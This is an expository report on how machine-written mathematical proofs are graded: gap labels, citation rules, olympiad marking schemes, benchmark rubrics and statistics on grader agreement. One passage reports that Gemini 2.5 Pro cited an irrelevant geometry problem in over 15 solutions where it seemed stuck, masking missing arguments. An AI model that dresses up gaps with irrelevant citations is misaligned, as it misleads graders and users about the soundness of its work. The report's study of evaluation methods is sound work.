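This gives the prover more information than first-error labeling does, because a missing justification early in the proof doesn't hide a false claim later on. Under the prompt, a solution is still correct only if it justifies every step rigorously, so a proof with gaps needs more work.

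A verifier's accuracy in applying the two labels depends on its ability to do the mathematics the proof leaves out. If a proof asserts a false lemma without an argument, the verifier must discover that the lemma is false to call it a critical error. A verifier that can't settle the lemma will probably label it a justification gap and assume it, and every later step will then depend on a false statement.

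### Citing a theorem without proving it

A proof can cite a result from the literature instead of proving it. Mathematicians do this all the time, and in De Toffoli's view they usually need only be able to point to a reliable source or produce the argument themselves. A competition problem is a test, though, and citing a powerful theorem can let the contestant skip the reasoning being tested.

Dekoninck and colleagues told judges to accept any theorem that an online search finds immediately and that has a Wikipedia article. The instructions for the models writing the proofs were slightly different. The models could use a result famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, but they would get a grade of zero for using a result from a paper if it wouldn't be taught in high school or early undergraduate courses.

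A proof that cites Dirichlet's theorem could get different grades under these rules. The theorem, which states that the sequence a, a + d, a + 2d and so on contains infinitely many primes if a and d have no common factor, has a Wikipedia article, but its proof is well beyond an early undergraduate course. A judge who follows the judges' rule would accept the citation, while one who enforces the prompt literally might give the proof zero.

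The Wikipedia rule also has a loophole. Wikipedia's article on harmonic numbers mentions that none of them except the first is a whole number, so a model asked to prove this could cite the fact itself. A sensible judge would reject that proof, but the rule as written gives no reason to. The rule could be amended to forbid citing a result that is equivalent to the problem or makes it trivial. Judges would then have to decide what counts as trivial, a question the Wikipedia rule was meant to avoid.

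### One proof with three omissions

A short proof shows that the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is not a whole number for any n ≥ 2.

1. Write n as 2m or 2m + 1, with m at least 2.
2. By Bertrand's postulate, there is a prime p with m < p < 2m.
3. Since 2p is greater than n, p is the only multiple of p among 1, 2, …, n.
4. If we multiply the sum by n!/p, every term except 1/p becomes a whole number, and 1/p does not.
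5. So the sum can't be a whole number.

The fourth step omits a routine calculation. For any k other than p, n!/k still contains the factor p, so it is divisible by p. For k = p, no remaining factor is a multiple of p, so n!/p is not divisible by p.

The second step cites Bertrand's postulate, a classical theorem that there is a prime strictly between m and 2m for every m greater than 1. Chebyshev proved it in the nineteenth century, and its standard proofs are all much longer than this solution.

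Finally, the proof does not cover n = 2 and n = 3, because it starts from m = 2. The sums are 3/2 and 11/6, so the result holds in both cases. The omission is easy to overlook because none of the five steps is false.

The verdicts below come from applying each standard to these omissions:

| Standard | Calculation | Bertrand's postulate | n = 2 and 3 | Whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, as written | missing | needs a proof | missing | not a proof |
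| Hamami's conditions | acceptable | acceptable if it is part of the reader's training | acceptable, quick to fill | rigorous |
| De Toffoli | acceptable | accepted premise | minor, easy to fix | proof |
| Open Proof Corpus guidelines | one point off | allowed | one point off | 5 of 7, correct |
| Pass mark of 6 | one point off | allowed | one point off | 5 of 7, fails |
| Huang and Yang's prompt | justification gap | probably no objection | justification gap | needs more work |

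Under the Open Proof Corpus guidelines, the proof only just passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) counts a proof as passing only if it earns at least six points, so this proof would fail with the same deductions. A more lenient judge might deduct nothing for the calculation, and the proof would then pass under both rules.

The table omits Fallis's categories because a reader can't tell from the text alone which one applies. The missing calculation is an enthymematic gap if the author did it and an untraversed gap otherwise. The proof also reads the same whether the author decided that n = 2 and 3 weren't worth a line, which is an intentional gap, or forgot them, which is an oversight.

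Hamami's second test, which he calls the rigor game, also depends on the author. One mathematician claims that a proof is rigorous, and another may challenge any premise or inference. The defender can only report what she knew and did before making the claim. A defender who had never considered the cases n = 2 and 3 would lose, although any reader could fill the gap in seconds. The proof can be rigorous even if its author was not entitled to claim that it was.

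By Thurston's standard, whether the proof may leave these gaps would depend on its readers. Number theorists would hardly notice them. A teacher marking a first course might insist that all three be filled, and also object that Bertrand's postulate is unnecessary, because a similar argument works with the largest power of 2 up to n in place of p and also covers n = 2 and 3.

### What fluent prose used to show

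Readers who accept a gap without filling it usually do so partly because they trust the author. Good mathematical writing has long supported that trust, because someone who emphasizes the right points and explains the hard parts at length probably understands the argument. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, "but AI has broken that signal." He warns that people might accept machine arguments because they look rigorous.

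A small calculation shows how much a reader loses. Suppose that 80% of the authors who leave a certain gap could fill it, and that 90% of these write well, compared with 20% of the others. Among the authors who write well, the share who could fill the gap is then

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 95%

Suppose that a language model could also fill the gap 80% of the time, but writes well in 95% of those cases and in 90% of the rest. Good writing then raises the probability that the model could fill the gap only from 80% to about 81%. The model may be as capable as the human authors on average, but a reader can learn almost nothing from its prose about whether it could fill this particular gap.

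Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 of its solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, often when the task had nothing to do with geometry. One such task was about contestants who pay to move forward in a queue. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that the citations consistently appeared where the model seemed stuck, so a reader who trusted them would have overlooked a missing argument.

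The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that automated techniques can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. It suggests that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments or, where appropriate, formal verification, which removes the need to trust the author about gaps.

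A grader can also ask the model to fill the gap. If the model succeeds, the step was sound and the grader has a better proof to judge. But the model may have found the missing argument only after being asked, so its answer doesn't show that it had the argument when writing the original proof. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more when the label will be used to train a model, because marking the original text "correct" also rewards the unsupported assertion.

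## What a grade on a whole proof means

A grade depends on the scale as well as the proof. The harmonic-number proof passes if the pass mark is five points and fails if it is six, even if every grader agrees about what the proof omits.

The simplest scale, which the Open Proof Corpus uses, has two grades, correct and incorrect. This is the distinction most readers care about, but a proof that lacks one lemma gets the same grade as a blank page.

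Olympiads grade proofs in whole points from 0 to 7, so the grade also reflects how far the solver got. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for this finer scale because graders will always differ somewhat about how much justification a claim needs. Such differences matter less on a seven-point scale than when graders can only choose correct or incorrect. But the number doesn't show why a proof lost points, since a 5 can mean two careless omissions or one missing lemma.

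Other scales allow only a few values. To test model graders, Luong and colleagues sorted human scores into four categories: 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0. They counted the middle two as 6 and 1, so proofs with scores of 4 and 3 ended up five points apart. Even a grader that always picked the right category would be off by 3.9% of the scale on average, or about a quarter of a point.

### How the International Mathematical Olympiad settles a score

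Each of the six IMO problems is worth 7 points. The host country's organizers draft a marking scheme for each problem, and the Jury, made up of the national team leaders, approves it.

Each team's leader and deputy read their contestants' solutions and then meet the coordinators, mathematicians the host country recruits. The leader argues for a score under the marking scheme, and the coordinators, who see solutions from many countries, check that the same work earns the same points everywhere. The two sides negotiate until they agree on one number. If they can't, the case goes to the chief coordinator and then, if necessary, to the Jury. For the host's own team, the leader of the country that proposed the problem takes the coordinators' place.

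A laboratory that grades its own model can have a good marking scheme and qualified graders, but it usually lacks an outside body to approve the scheme, a coordinator with no stake in the score, and a way to appeal. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that IMO coordinators had graded its model's solutions. OpenAI announced that three former medalists had graded its model's proofs independently and agreed on every score, but OpenAI had chosen the graders.

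IMO-ProofBench, Luong and colleagues' set of 60 proof problems, also lacks these safeguards. Google DeepMind assembled the problems, wrote the grading guidelines and organized the grading. Its own model scored 65.7% on the harder half, and the best model from another company scored 23.3%. This doesn't show that the graders were biased, and the team released 1,000 graded solutions that outsiders can check.

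### Drafting marking schemes with a model

IMO marking schemes rarely become public, so teams that grade machine proofs have to write their own. For ProofBench, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used 145 problems from six competitions and one proof of each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes from the official solutions. Each draft had three parts:

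- checkpoints worth seven points in total, with at least four for the main idea
- observations that earn nothing, such as a conjecture without a proof
- deductions, of which graders apply only the largest

During development, two experts rated the draft schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 means as good as an expert's. In the last round, both gave 35 of the 36 drafts a 2 or 3. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and high-quality. The most serious complaint was that many drafts gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula.

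Before the main grading, two experts calibrated on 108 proofs, three for each of 36 problems. They graded independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the protocol, then shared what they had learned with the other graders. If two graders later differed by more than a point, they had to agree first on one of four bands (0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7) and then on a score. This resembles IMO coordination, except that neither grader represents the contestant.

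Graders could also look at a model's judgment of the proof before choosing a score. Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether similar help had biased their judges, but Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. If the model's judgments influenced the graders, the dataset would make model graders look more accurate than they are.

The human scores also seem to depend on the particular grading scheme. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini draft new schemes with the same prompt, the average gap between a model grader's scores and the experts' rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points, even though the experts had treated the original schemes as guidance rather than as checklists.

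### The rubrics of IMO-ProofBench and QEDBENCH

IMO-ProofBench has guidelines for each problem and a general rubric with four grades. *QEDBENCH* uses six grades for its university-level proofs, and a proof needs a grade of 0.9 or more to pass.

| Benchmark | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 7 | complete, correct and rigorous |
| | 6 | almost correct, with minor errors |
| | 1 | mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
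| | 0 | completely incorrect or irrelevant |
| QEDBENCH | 1.0 | complete, with everything beyond common knowledge proved |
| | 0.9 | one small oversight, such as a missing edge case |
| | 0.75 | one small error that doesn't affect the rest |
| | 0.5 | several small errors, or a medium one that affects later parts |
| | 0.25 | many errors, or a large one near the start |
| | 0 | no proof, or a proof of something else |

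Human graders for IMO-ProofBench could choose any whole number from 0 to 7, but the model grader had to choose one of four grades.

A proof with a small calculation error can still earn 6 of 7 points on IMO-ProofBench, but under the QEDBENCH rubric the mistake counts as an error rather than an oversight, so the proof gets 0.75 and fails.

For every QEDBENCH problem, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two more detailed rubrics, which human experts then revised. The expert rubric lets a proof skip whatever a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric allows only methods from the relevant course. Human graders used only the expert rubric, while model graders used both.

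### One incomplete proof on every scale

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, which is in ProofBench, concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every degree-k factor of P with real coefficients has a zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The scheme gives points for four steps:

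1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots. (1 point)
2. Leave out each of these roots in turn, which gives k + 1 factors of degree k. Each has a zero among its k − 1 middle coefficients, so two of the factors have a zero in the same position. (2 points)
3. Remove both of the corresponding roots. The remaining polynomial has two neighboring coefficients equal to zero. (2 points)
4. Prove that a polynomial like this can't have only distinct real roots. (2 points)

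Suppose a solver does the first three steps perfectly and then writes that the fourth is trivial. It is true, but its proof takes a short argument with derivatives or a rule about sign changes. These are the grades that the different scales would give:

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench scheme | 5 | 1 + 2 + 2, nothing for an unproved lemma |
| Correct or incorrect, five points to pass | correct | 5 points |
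| Open Proof Corpus rule on "trivial" steps | incorrect | the reason isn't immediately obvious |
| IMO-ProofBench, human grader | perhaps 5 | any whole number is allowed |
| IMO-ProofBench, model grader | 1 or 0 | 6 is ruled out for unjustified claims |
| Four categories for testing graders | "almost", counted as 6 | if the human score is 5 |
| QEDBENCH | 0.9 or 0.5 | a small oversight or a medium-sized mistake |

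The Open Proof Corpus appears twice because its five-point pass mark and its rule about trivial steps give opposite verdicts here. The QEDBENCH rubric has no obvious place for a single large omission. A grader who thinks a specialist would know the lemma could give 0.9, which is a pass.

The ProofBench scheme also limits a proof to 5 points if its argument for the lemma is flawed. A solver who gives a flawed argument can therefore get the same score as one who gives none.

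### Proofs that take another route

All three benchmarks allow full marks for a complete proof that differs from the reference solution. *QEDBENCH* explicitly instructed its graders to allow this, but notes in its limitations section that they may have undercounted valid but unusual proofs. Its course-specific rubrics are stricter. In one graph problem, full marks require methods from the course, so a correct proof using more advanced theory would presumably lose points.

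Incomplete proofs are more of a problem, because the checkpoints come from the reference solution. Suppose that another solver of the polynomial problem also assumes that all roots are real, but builds a factor by choosing one root at a time so that no coefficient becomes zero. When the factor has degree j − 1, at most j − 1 values of the next root would produce a zero. There are n − j + 1 unused roots, so the solver can always find a suitable one up to degree k if

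n ≥ 2k − 1

This proves the theorem for all such n, including every case with k = 1 or k = 2. The scheme gives the solver one point, for the complete proof of k = 1, because nothing else in the proof matches a checkpoint. A low score is defensible, since the remaining cases are the hard ones. But the scheme would give the same point to someone who proved only k = 1, which takes one line.

Ma and colleagues' annotators noticed this issue in the drafts. For one problem from another olympiad, the model had divided partial credit among the steps of the official solution, while the official scheme based points on the strength of the bound the contestant proved.

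IMO-ProofBench has a similar weakness. Its model grader is instructed to give the single point for partial results only if the guidelines mention them. In one geometry problem, a model used an approach that the guidelines didn't cover. The proof's key lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but with that condition the lemma followed immediately. The human grader gave the proof 6 points and the model grader gave it 0.

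### Choosing a pass mark

Researchers often turn scores into pass or fail verdicts to report accuracy. Suppose that an expert and a model grade the same ten proofs:

| Proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If we treat the expert's verdicts as correct, the model's accuracy depends on the pass mark:

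| Pass mark | Expert passes | Model passes | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 3 | 3 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 6 and above | 5 | 6 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 and above | 6 | 6 | 100% | 1.00 |

The scores are the same in every row. Lowering the pass mark doesn't always raise accuracy, which is lowest at the pass mark that separates the most pairs of scores. The last proof has the largest disagreement, 0 against 3, but it never lowers accuracy because both scores fail at every pass mark.

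The pass mark can also change which model looks better. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on different data and had each write 1,440 olympiad proofs, which model judges scored. One copy learned only from solutions that a larger model had found unaided. A second copy also learned from solutions that the larger model had completed with hints. With a pass mark of 5, the second copy had more passing proofs than the first, 62 to 48. With a pass mark of 6, it had fewer, 25 to 29. These differences are small, and Mahdavi and colleagues warn that a comparison at a single threshold needs a larger set of problems.

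### Progress and correctness

One objection to the 0 to 7 scale is that it measures progress rather than correctness. If a proof gets 5 points, nobody can rely on the theorem until the missing part is supplied. Averages also don't show how many proofs are complete. Google DeepMind's model scored 65.7% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, which is 138 of 210 points. That could be 19 complete proofs and a few points elsewhere, or 30 incomplete proofs with 4 or 5 points each. Luong and colleagues say that most olympiad solutions get either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, which makes the second possibility unlikely.

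A numerical score shows both whether a proof is complete and how much partial credit it earned. Anyone who cares only about complete proofs can count the 7s, but the label "incorrect" can't be converted back into a score. Developers who use grades for training or selection also need to distinguish between failures. *QEDBENCH* reports that many proofs in analysis are plausible but have a fatal gap, and argues that a reward model trained only on binary labels would miss the partial understanding they show.

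Ma and colleagues tested whether finer scores help model graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs chosen with 0 to 7 scores an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a simple correct-or-incorrect grader and 4.62 for the best possible choices. The finer grader also had reference solutions, marking schemes and five attempts at each score, so the scale may explain only part of its lead.

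The reply works only if graders reserve 7 for complete proofs. The experts for ProofBench had to agree exactly on which proofs deserved a 7, but only approximately on intermediate scores.

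## How often human graders disagree

A marking scheme sets the deduction for a missing lemma, but a grader still has to notice that the lemma is missing. To measure how reliably this happens, researchers give the same proof to two graders and compare their verdicts. They report raw agreement and sometimes Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

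The largest comparison of this kind comes from the Open Proof Corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges from olympiad circles grade 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Six models wrote the proofs for 1,010 problems, mostly at high-school level. Judges saw the problem, any official solution, and the proof, but not the name of the model. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

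The judges had to work fast. Including the second gradings, they gave about 5,570 verdicts. That averages roughly 430 per judge, or 15 a day for four weeks with no days off, though the real shares were uneven. The team built its grading software because nobody could spend hours on each problem.

A second judge graded about 10% of the proofs, or some 500. The two verdicts matched in 90.4% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 points either way. To get kappa, we also need the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. Judges marked 43% of all proofs correct, so two people who handed out verdicts at random in that proportion would both say "correct" in 0.43² of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.57²:

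pₑ = 0.43² + 0.57² ≈ 0.51

κ = (0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.80

The judges' agreement exceeded chance by about 39 percentage points out of a possible 49, a kappa of about 0.8. That is far higher than the kappa of 0.34 for Uesato and colleagues' raters on grade-school solutions with correct answers, although raw agreement was similar.

Even so, the kappa of 0.80 probably slightly overstates how well the judges agree, because the corpus mixes easy and hard contests. The best model's average accuracy was 92% on the Irish olympiad and 18% on the IMO shortlist, so someone could guess many verdicts correctly from the contest name alone. Pooling the contests counts this predictable agreement as agreement beyond chance. Suppose that in a group of easy problems, 90% of the proofs are correct and two judges still agree on 90.4%. Kappa within that group would be only about 0.47.

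### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement is easy to measure, but users of the corpus want to know how many of its labels are wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues assume that every judge is wrong with the same probability p and that two judges err independently. The judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, and so

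p = (1 − √0.808) / 2 ≈ 0.05

Each judge is therefore wrong on about 5% of proofs. The confidence interval for the agreement rate translates into a range of 3.6% to 6.5%. (The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.95. Judges who are nearly always wrong would agree just as often, so agreement alone can't rule them out, though common sense can.)

Most of this result holds without the assumptions. A verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", so when two judges disagree, exactly one is wrong. They disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs, so at least 4.8% of their verdicts were wrong. The formula adds only the cases in which both judges are wrong, estimated at p², or about one proof in 400. That would be one or two of the 500 proofs that two judges graded.

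The 5% figure depends entirely on the assumption that judges err independently. If both judges miss the same flaw, that counts as agreement. So 5% is close to the lowest error rate compatible with the measured agreement, and the true rate depends on how often judges miss the same flaws.

### Overlooked errors

During the project, a coordinator reviewed the disagreements to find their causes. Some came from ambiguous instructions, which the team then improved. Most occurred when one judge missed an error in the proof, which better instructions can't prevent.

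It follows that the mistakes mostly go in one direction. Judges accept flawed proofs more often than they reject sound ones, whereas the formula treats both mistakes as equally likely. Suppose instead that judges never reject a sound proof and miss the flaw in a share m of the flawed ones, still independently. If f is the share of proofs that are flawed, then

f(1 − m) = 0.57 and 2fm(1 − m) = 0.096

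In the first equation, judges reject 57% of proofs, and in the second, they disagree on 9.6%. Dividing the second by the first gives m ≈ 0.084, and then f ≈ 0.62. The overall error rate is still about 5%, but all the wrong labels are now among the proofs marked correct, and about 12% of those are flawed. For someone who wants to train a model on examples of good proofs, that 12% is more useful to know than the overall error rate.

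The other weak point is independence, since a flaw that one competent judge overlooks is usually a subtle one. In the next table, judges catch every obvious flaw, and some proofs have a subtle flaw that each judge misses with the probability shown. The first row is the case just described, in which all flaws are equally easy to miss. Every row produces exactly 90.4% agreement:

| Chance that a judge misses the flaw | Proofs with such a flaw | Wrong labels | Flawed proofs among those marked correct |
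|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62% | 5% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 7% | 16% |
| 50% | 19% | 10% | 22% |
| 70% | 23% | 16% | 37% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for contest problems, where judges usually have a reference solution, but the agreement rate can't rule it out. A third judge could test it by spending an hour on each proof that both judges accepted. There should be about 190 of these, and about two are flawed if judges miss flaws independently. The check would show whether the number is closer to two or to twenty.

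Two features of the project make it more likely that both judges missed the same errors. Both could see the official solution, which draws attention to the same key steps. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw the same list of possible problems, compiled by o4-mini. Judges reported that the list made them faster and better at finding errors, but it could also have led both of them to check the listed places and skim the rest. The team's test for bias suggests that judges didn't defer to the model, but it didn't measure whether they became more likely to miss the same errors.

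About 105 of the roughly 500 proofs with two gradings come from the pilot, in which four experienced judges used instructions that the team later revised. The unfinished instructions probably lowered agreement and the judges' experience probably raised it, so their net effect is unclear. Abstentions raise the measured agreement, because a proof that a judge finds too convoluted to grade is never counted as a disagreement.

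The uncertainty flags support the coordinator's diagnosis. Judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs that two of them graded but flagged fewer than 3% of the whole corpus as uncertain. Unless flags were much more common among those proofs, most disagreements occurred where neither judge had expressed doubt. Overlooked errors would produce this pattern, because a judge who misses an error has no reason to feel unsure.

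### Agreement on finer scales

Graders have more ways to disagree when they can choose from more than two grades, a point Dekoninck and colleagues make about model graders. *Proof or Bluff?*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, scored models' proofs of the six problems from the 2025 USA Math Olympiad and found that models were poor graders. Dekoninck and colleagues got better results, and they attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's finer scale and partly to its small set of problems and older models.

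Ma and colleagues had five experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience score 435 proofs from 0 to 7 for ProofBench. More than one expert graded about 178 of the proofs (41%), and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. On the other 22 or so, the experts were at least two points apart, even though they had the same marking scheme and had calibrated together beforehand.

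The 87.5% is not comparable with the 90.4% above. Two people who picked scores from 0 to 7 at random would land within a point of each other 34% of the time, and more often if they knew that most machine proofs in the set earn few points. Scores of 5 and 6 also count as agreement, even though with a pass mark of 6 one grader would pass the proof and the other would fail it.

*QEDBENCH* assigned each of its 272 university-level problems to two experts whenever possible, and a third expert settled disagreements. The 48 experts graded only problems in areas where they had published. If each expert were independently wrong on 5% of pass-or-fail verdicts, fewer than 1% of the final verdicts would be wrong. But the third expert read only the disputed proofs, so an error that the first two both missed stayed in the data. *QEDBENCH* is the largest set of university-level proofs with human grades,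 but its main text doesn't report how often the first two experts agreed.

The best evidence on graduate mathematics is much smaller. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, asked five models to prove 11 results in graph theory, once with a plain question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three evaluators who had taught and graded graduate courses read all the answers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. These are the kappas for each pair of evaluators:

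| Evaluators | Plain question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The average kappas are clearly lower than the 0.80 for contest proofs, partly because chance agreement is higher. The evaluators accepted only about a quarter of the answers, which puts chance agreement at around 63%. At that level, a kappa of 0.68 corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%, close to the 90.4% for the Open Proof Corpus.

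The kappa values are also very noisy because there are only 55 answers under each prompt. A single disputed answer changes kappa by about 0.05, and the confidence interval around 0.68 is about ±0.23. The drop from 0.77 to 0.48 for the first two evaluators amounts to about six answers. Nader and colleagues attribute it to how experts draw the line for partial credit, which is plausible, but they don't test whether the drop could be due to chance.

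### Four reasons to disagree

An overlooked error is easiest to understand from an example. DeepSeek's R1 model had to work with positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and wanted to show that

S = (a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1)

is at least 2. It proved that S ≥ 3 − T/3, where T is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. It then proved that T ≥ 3, and concluded that S ≥ 3 − 1 = 2. Both inequalities are true, and so is the conclusion. But a larger T makes 3 − T/3 smaller, so the second inequality shows that the bound is at most 2, which is no help. With a = 64 and b = c = 1/8, for instance, T is 5 and the argument only proves that S ≥ 4/3.

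Dekoninck and colleagues say that models often reverse inequalities without justification. A judge on the fifteenth proof of the day could easily miss this, because only one sign is wrong and every other line is correct. In geometry, models mix up which angles are equal, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an isosceles triangle whose base it had just identified correctly. When judges disagree over an error like these, they usually agree once one of them points to the line, so a second reader is a good remedy.

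Disagreements caused by different standards are harder to resolve, because both graders may have noticed everything relevant in the proof. About a quarter of the mathematicians in Inglis and colleagues' experiment accepted the calculus argument, so two of them picked at random would agree only about 62% of the time, and pointing out the gap changed few minds. That argument was chosen to divide people. Written guidelines should prevent most such conflicts, but not all. The experts for *QEDBENCH* were supposed to use a rubric that lets a proof skip what a specialist finds trivial, but they often deducted at least half the marks when a proof replaced a core derivation with an advanced theorem. If one expert grades this way and another follows the rubric, they will disagree even if they understand the proof equally well.

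Graders who give partial credit can also disagree about how much to deduct for a known flaw. Many *QEDBENCH* proofs in analysis were nearly right and scored 0.75, so whether they passed depended on whether the grader saw the flaw as an error or only an oversight. Nader and colleagues' evaluators each converted scores into verdicts without a common pass mark, so two of them could both give a proof 0.5 and then record opposite verdicts.

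Unfamiliar methods and unusual writing also make proofs harder to grade, though there's less evidence about how much. In *GTBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged nearly 4,000 words, and over 7,600 when it was told to reason step by step. GPT-5's answers averaged 243 and 310 words. The evaluators reported difficulty finding the main argument in the longer answers. Teams also tend to keep such cases out of their agreement figures, by letting judges abstain or by matching problems to specialists. This is sensible if the goal is good labels, but we can learn little from the published rates about proofs that no available grader is comfortable with.

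Nobody has published a count of how many disagreements have each cause. The coordinator's statement that most come from overlooked errors applies to olympiad problems graded with a yes-or-no verdict and detailed guidelines, which leave little room for the second and third causes. The proportions are probably different when graders use a finer scale, or in mathematics without an agreed level of detail.

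Outside these studies, agreement between human graders often can't be checked. For example, the 1,000 graded proofs that Luong and colleagues released have one human score each. The team also compared human grades with a model grader's on a separate set of 840 solutions by public models, and concluded that the model grader might notice details that human graders overlook. Without a second human score, it's hard to tell whether the human overlooked a detail or the two graders applied different standards.

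### AI entries at the olympiads

A difference of a point or two between graders hardly affects an average over hundreds of proofs, but it could have changed the medal results at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 of 42 points, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. The cutoff for gold was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver.

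Only Google DeepMind's score came from IMO coordinators. OpenAI finalized a score only when its three former medalists were unanimous, so we can't tell from its scores how often they agreed before comparing verdicts. The medalists also didn't have the official marking schemes.

This weakens OpenAI's claim more if one worries about small omissions than about serious errors. Three careful readers are unlikely to miss a serious error, unless it is so subtle that each has an even chance of missing it, in which case all three would miss it one time in eight. The lack of a marking scheme matters less for a complete proof than for a partial one, because a scheme mainly sets how many points incomplete work earns. But coordinators might still have taken off a point for a small omission, and losing one point would have changed the medal. OpenAI published its model's proofs, so outsiders can look for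 such omissions.

Huang and Yang also had no official grading to support their claim that the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold at the same contest when run with their prompts for solving and checking. Luong and colleagues later tested a version of this method on other problems, with human experts as graders. It earned 8 of 42 points on reworded problems from IMO 2024 and 22 of 42 on the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, while Google DeepMind's gold-medal model earned 32 and 29. These results suggest that the method doesn't reliably reach gold-medal level and that it would be worth having someone else grade the original solutions. They don't show that Huang and Yang graded too generously, because the problems were different.

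MathArena's entry in the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest may have had the best grading arrangement so far, because the contest's own jury graded it blind. Official graders who know they're reading a machine's work might be stricter or more lenient.

Past medalists checked the IMO 2026 results of AutoFyn and Magenta, but these aren't official scores. Magenta had only one marker, so there's no second verdict to compare with the first. AutoFyn's three reviewers all started from the same model-written audits, so they may have missed the same errors.

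## How research mathematicians judge machine-written proofs

Unlike an Olympiad judge, a mathematician who receives a machine-written proof of a new theorem has no official solution or marking scheme. Thousands of people can follow a contest proof, but often only a few colleagues know the subject of a new theorem well enough to help. Careful reading can take weeks, and the first verdict can be wrong, as it was for Dehn's lemma.

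### Ten questions with encrypted answers

Unpublished research results make useful test questions because someone knows the answer but a model can't look it up. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten such questions from their own research as *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas for larger papers, and each had a proof of about five pages or less.

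Even when one proof is known, an expert has to read each attempt, because a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. Abouzaid and colleagues set no grading scheme and did not grade what people sent in, so the first verdicts were informal.

According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions in the organizers' tests, but only two held up. Based on expert feedback, OpenAI first counted five attempts by an unreleased model as likely correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later raised the number to six. Mathematicians then found potential holes in at least one of them.

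OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, so the count doesn't show how often the model succeeds on its own. Lauren Williams, a First Proof organizer, asked in Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

For *RMA* (2026), mathematicians judged solutions to the same ten questions more formally. At least three experts assessed each problem independently, without knowing which system wrote each solution, and they could decline problems outside their expertise. A solution counted as correct if it established the requested result with "no substantive mathematical error or unresolved gap".

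The seventh question, about lattices in semisimple Lie groups (a kind of continuous symmetry group), shows why expertise in the right field matters. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers to it from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for research mathematics. One is valid, and the other has a well-hidden fatal error. Specialists on this question assume that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, although this isn't true in general. A careful reader from another field could object to that harmless assumption and miss the fatal error.

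### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves and had experts grade the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call public models many times to work on one problem. The four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new questions. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

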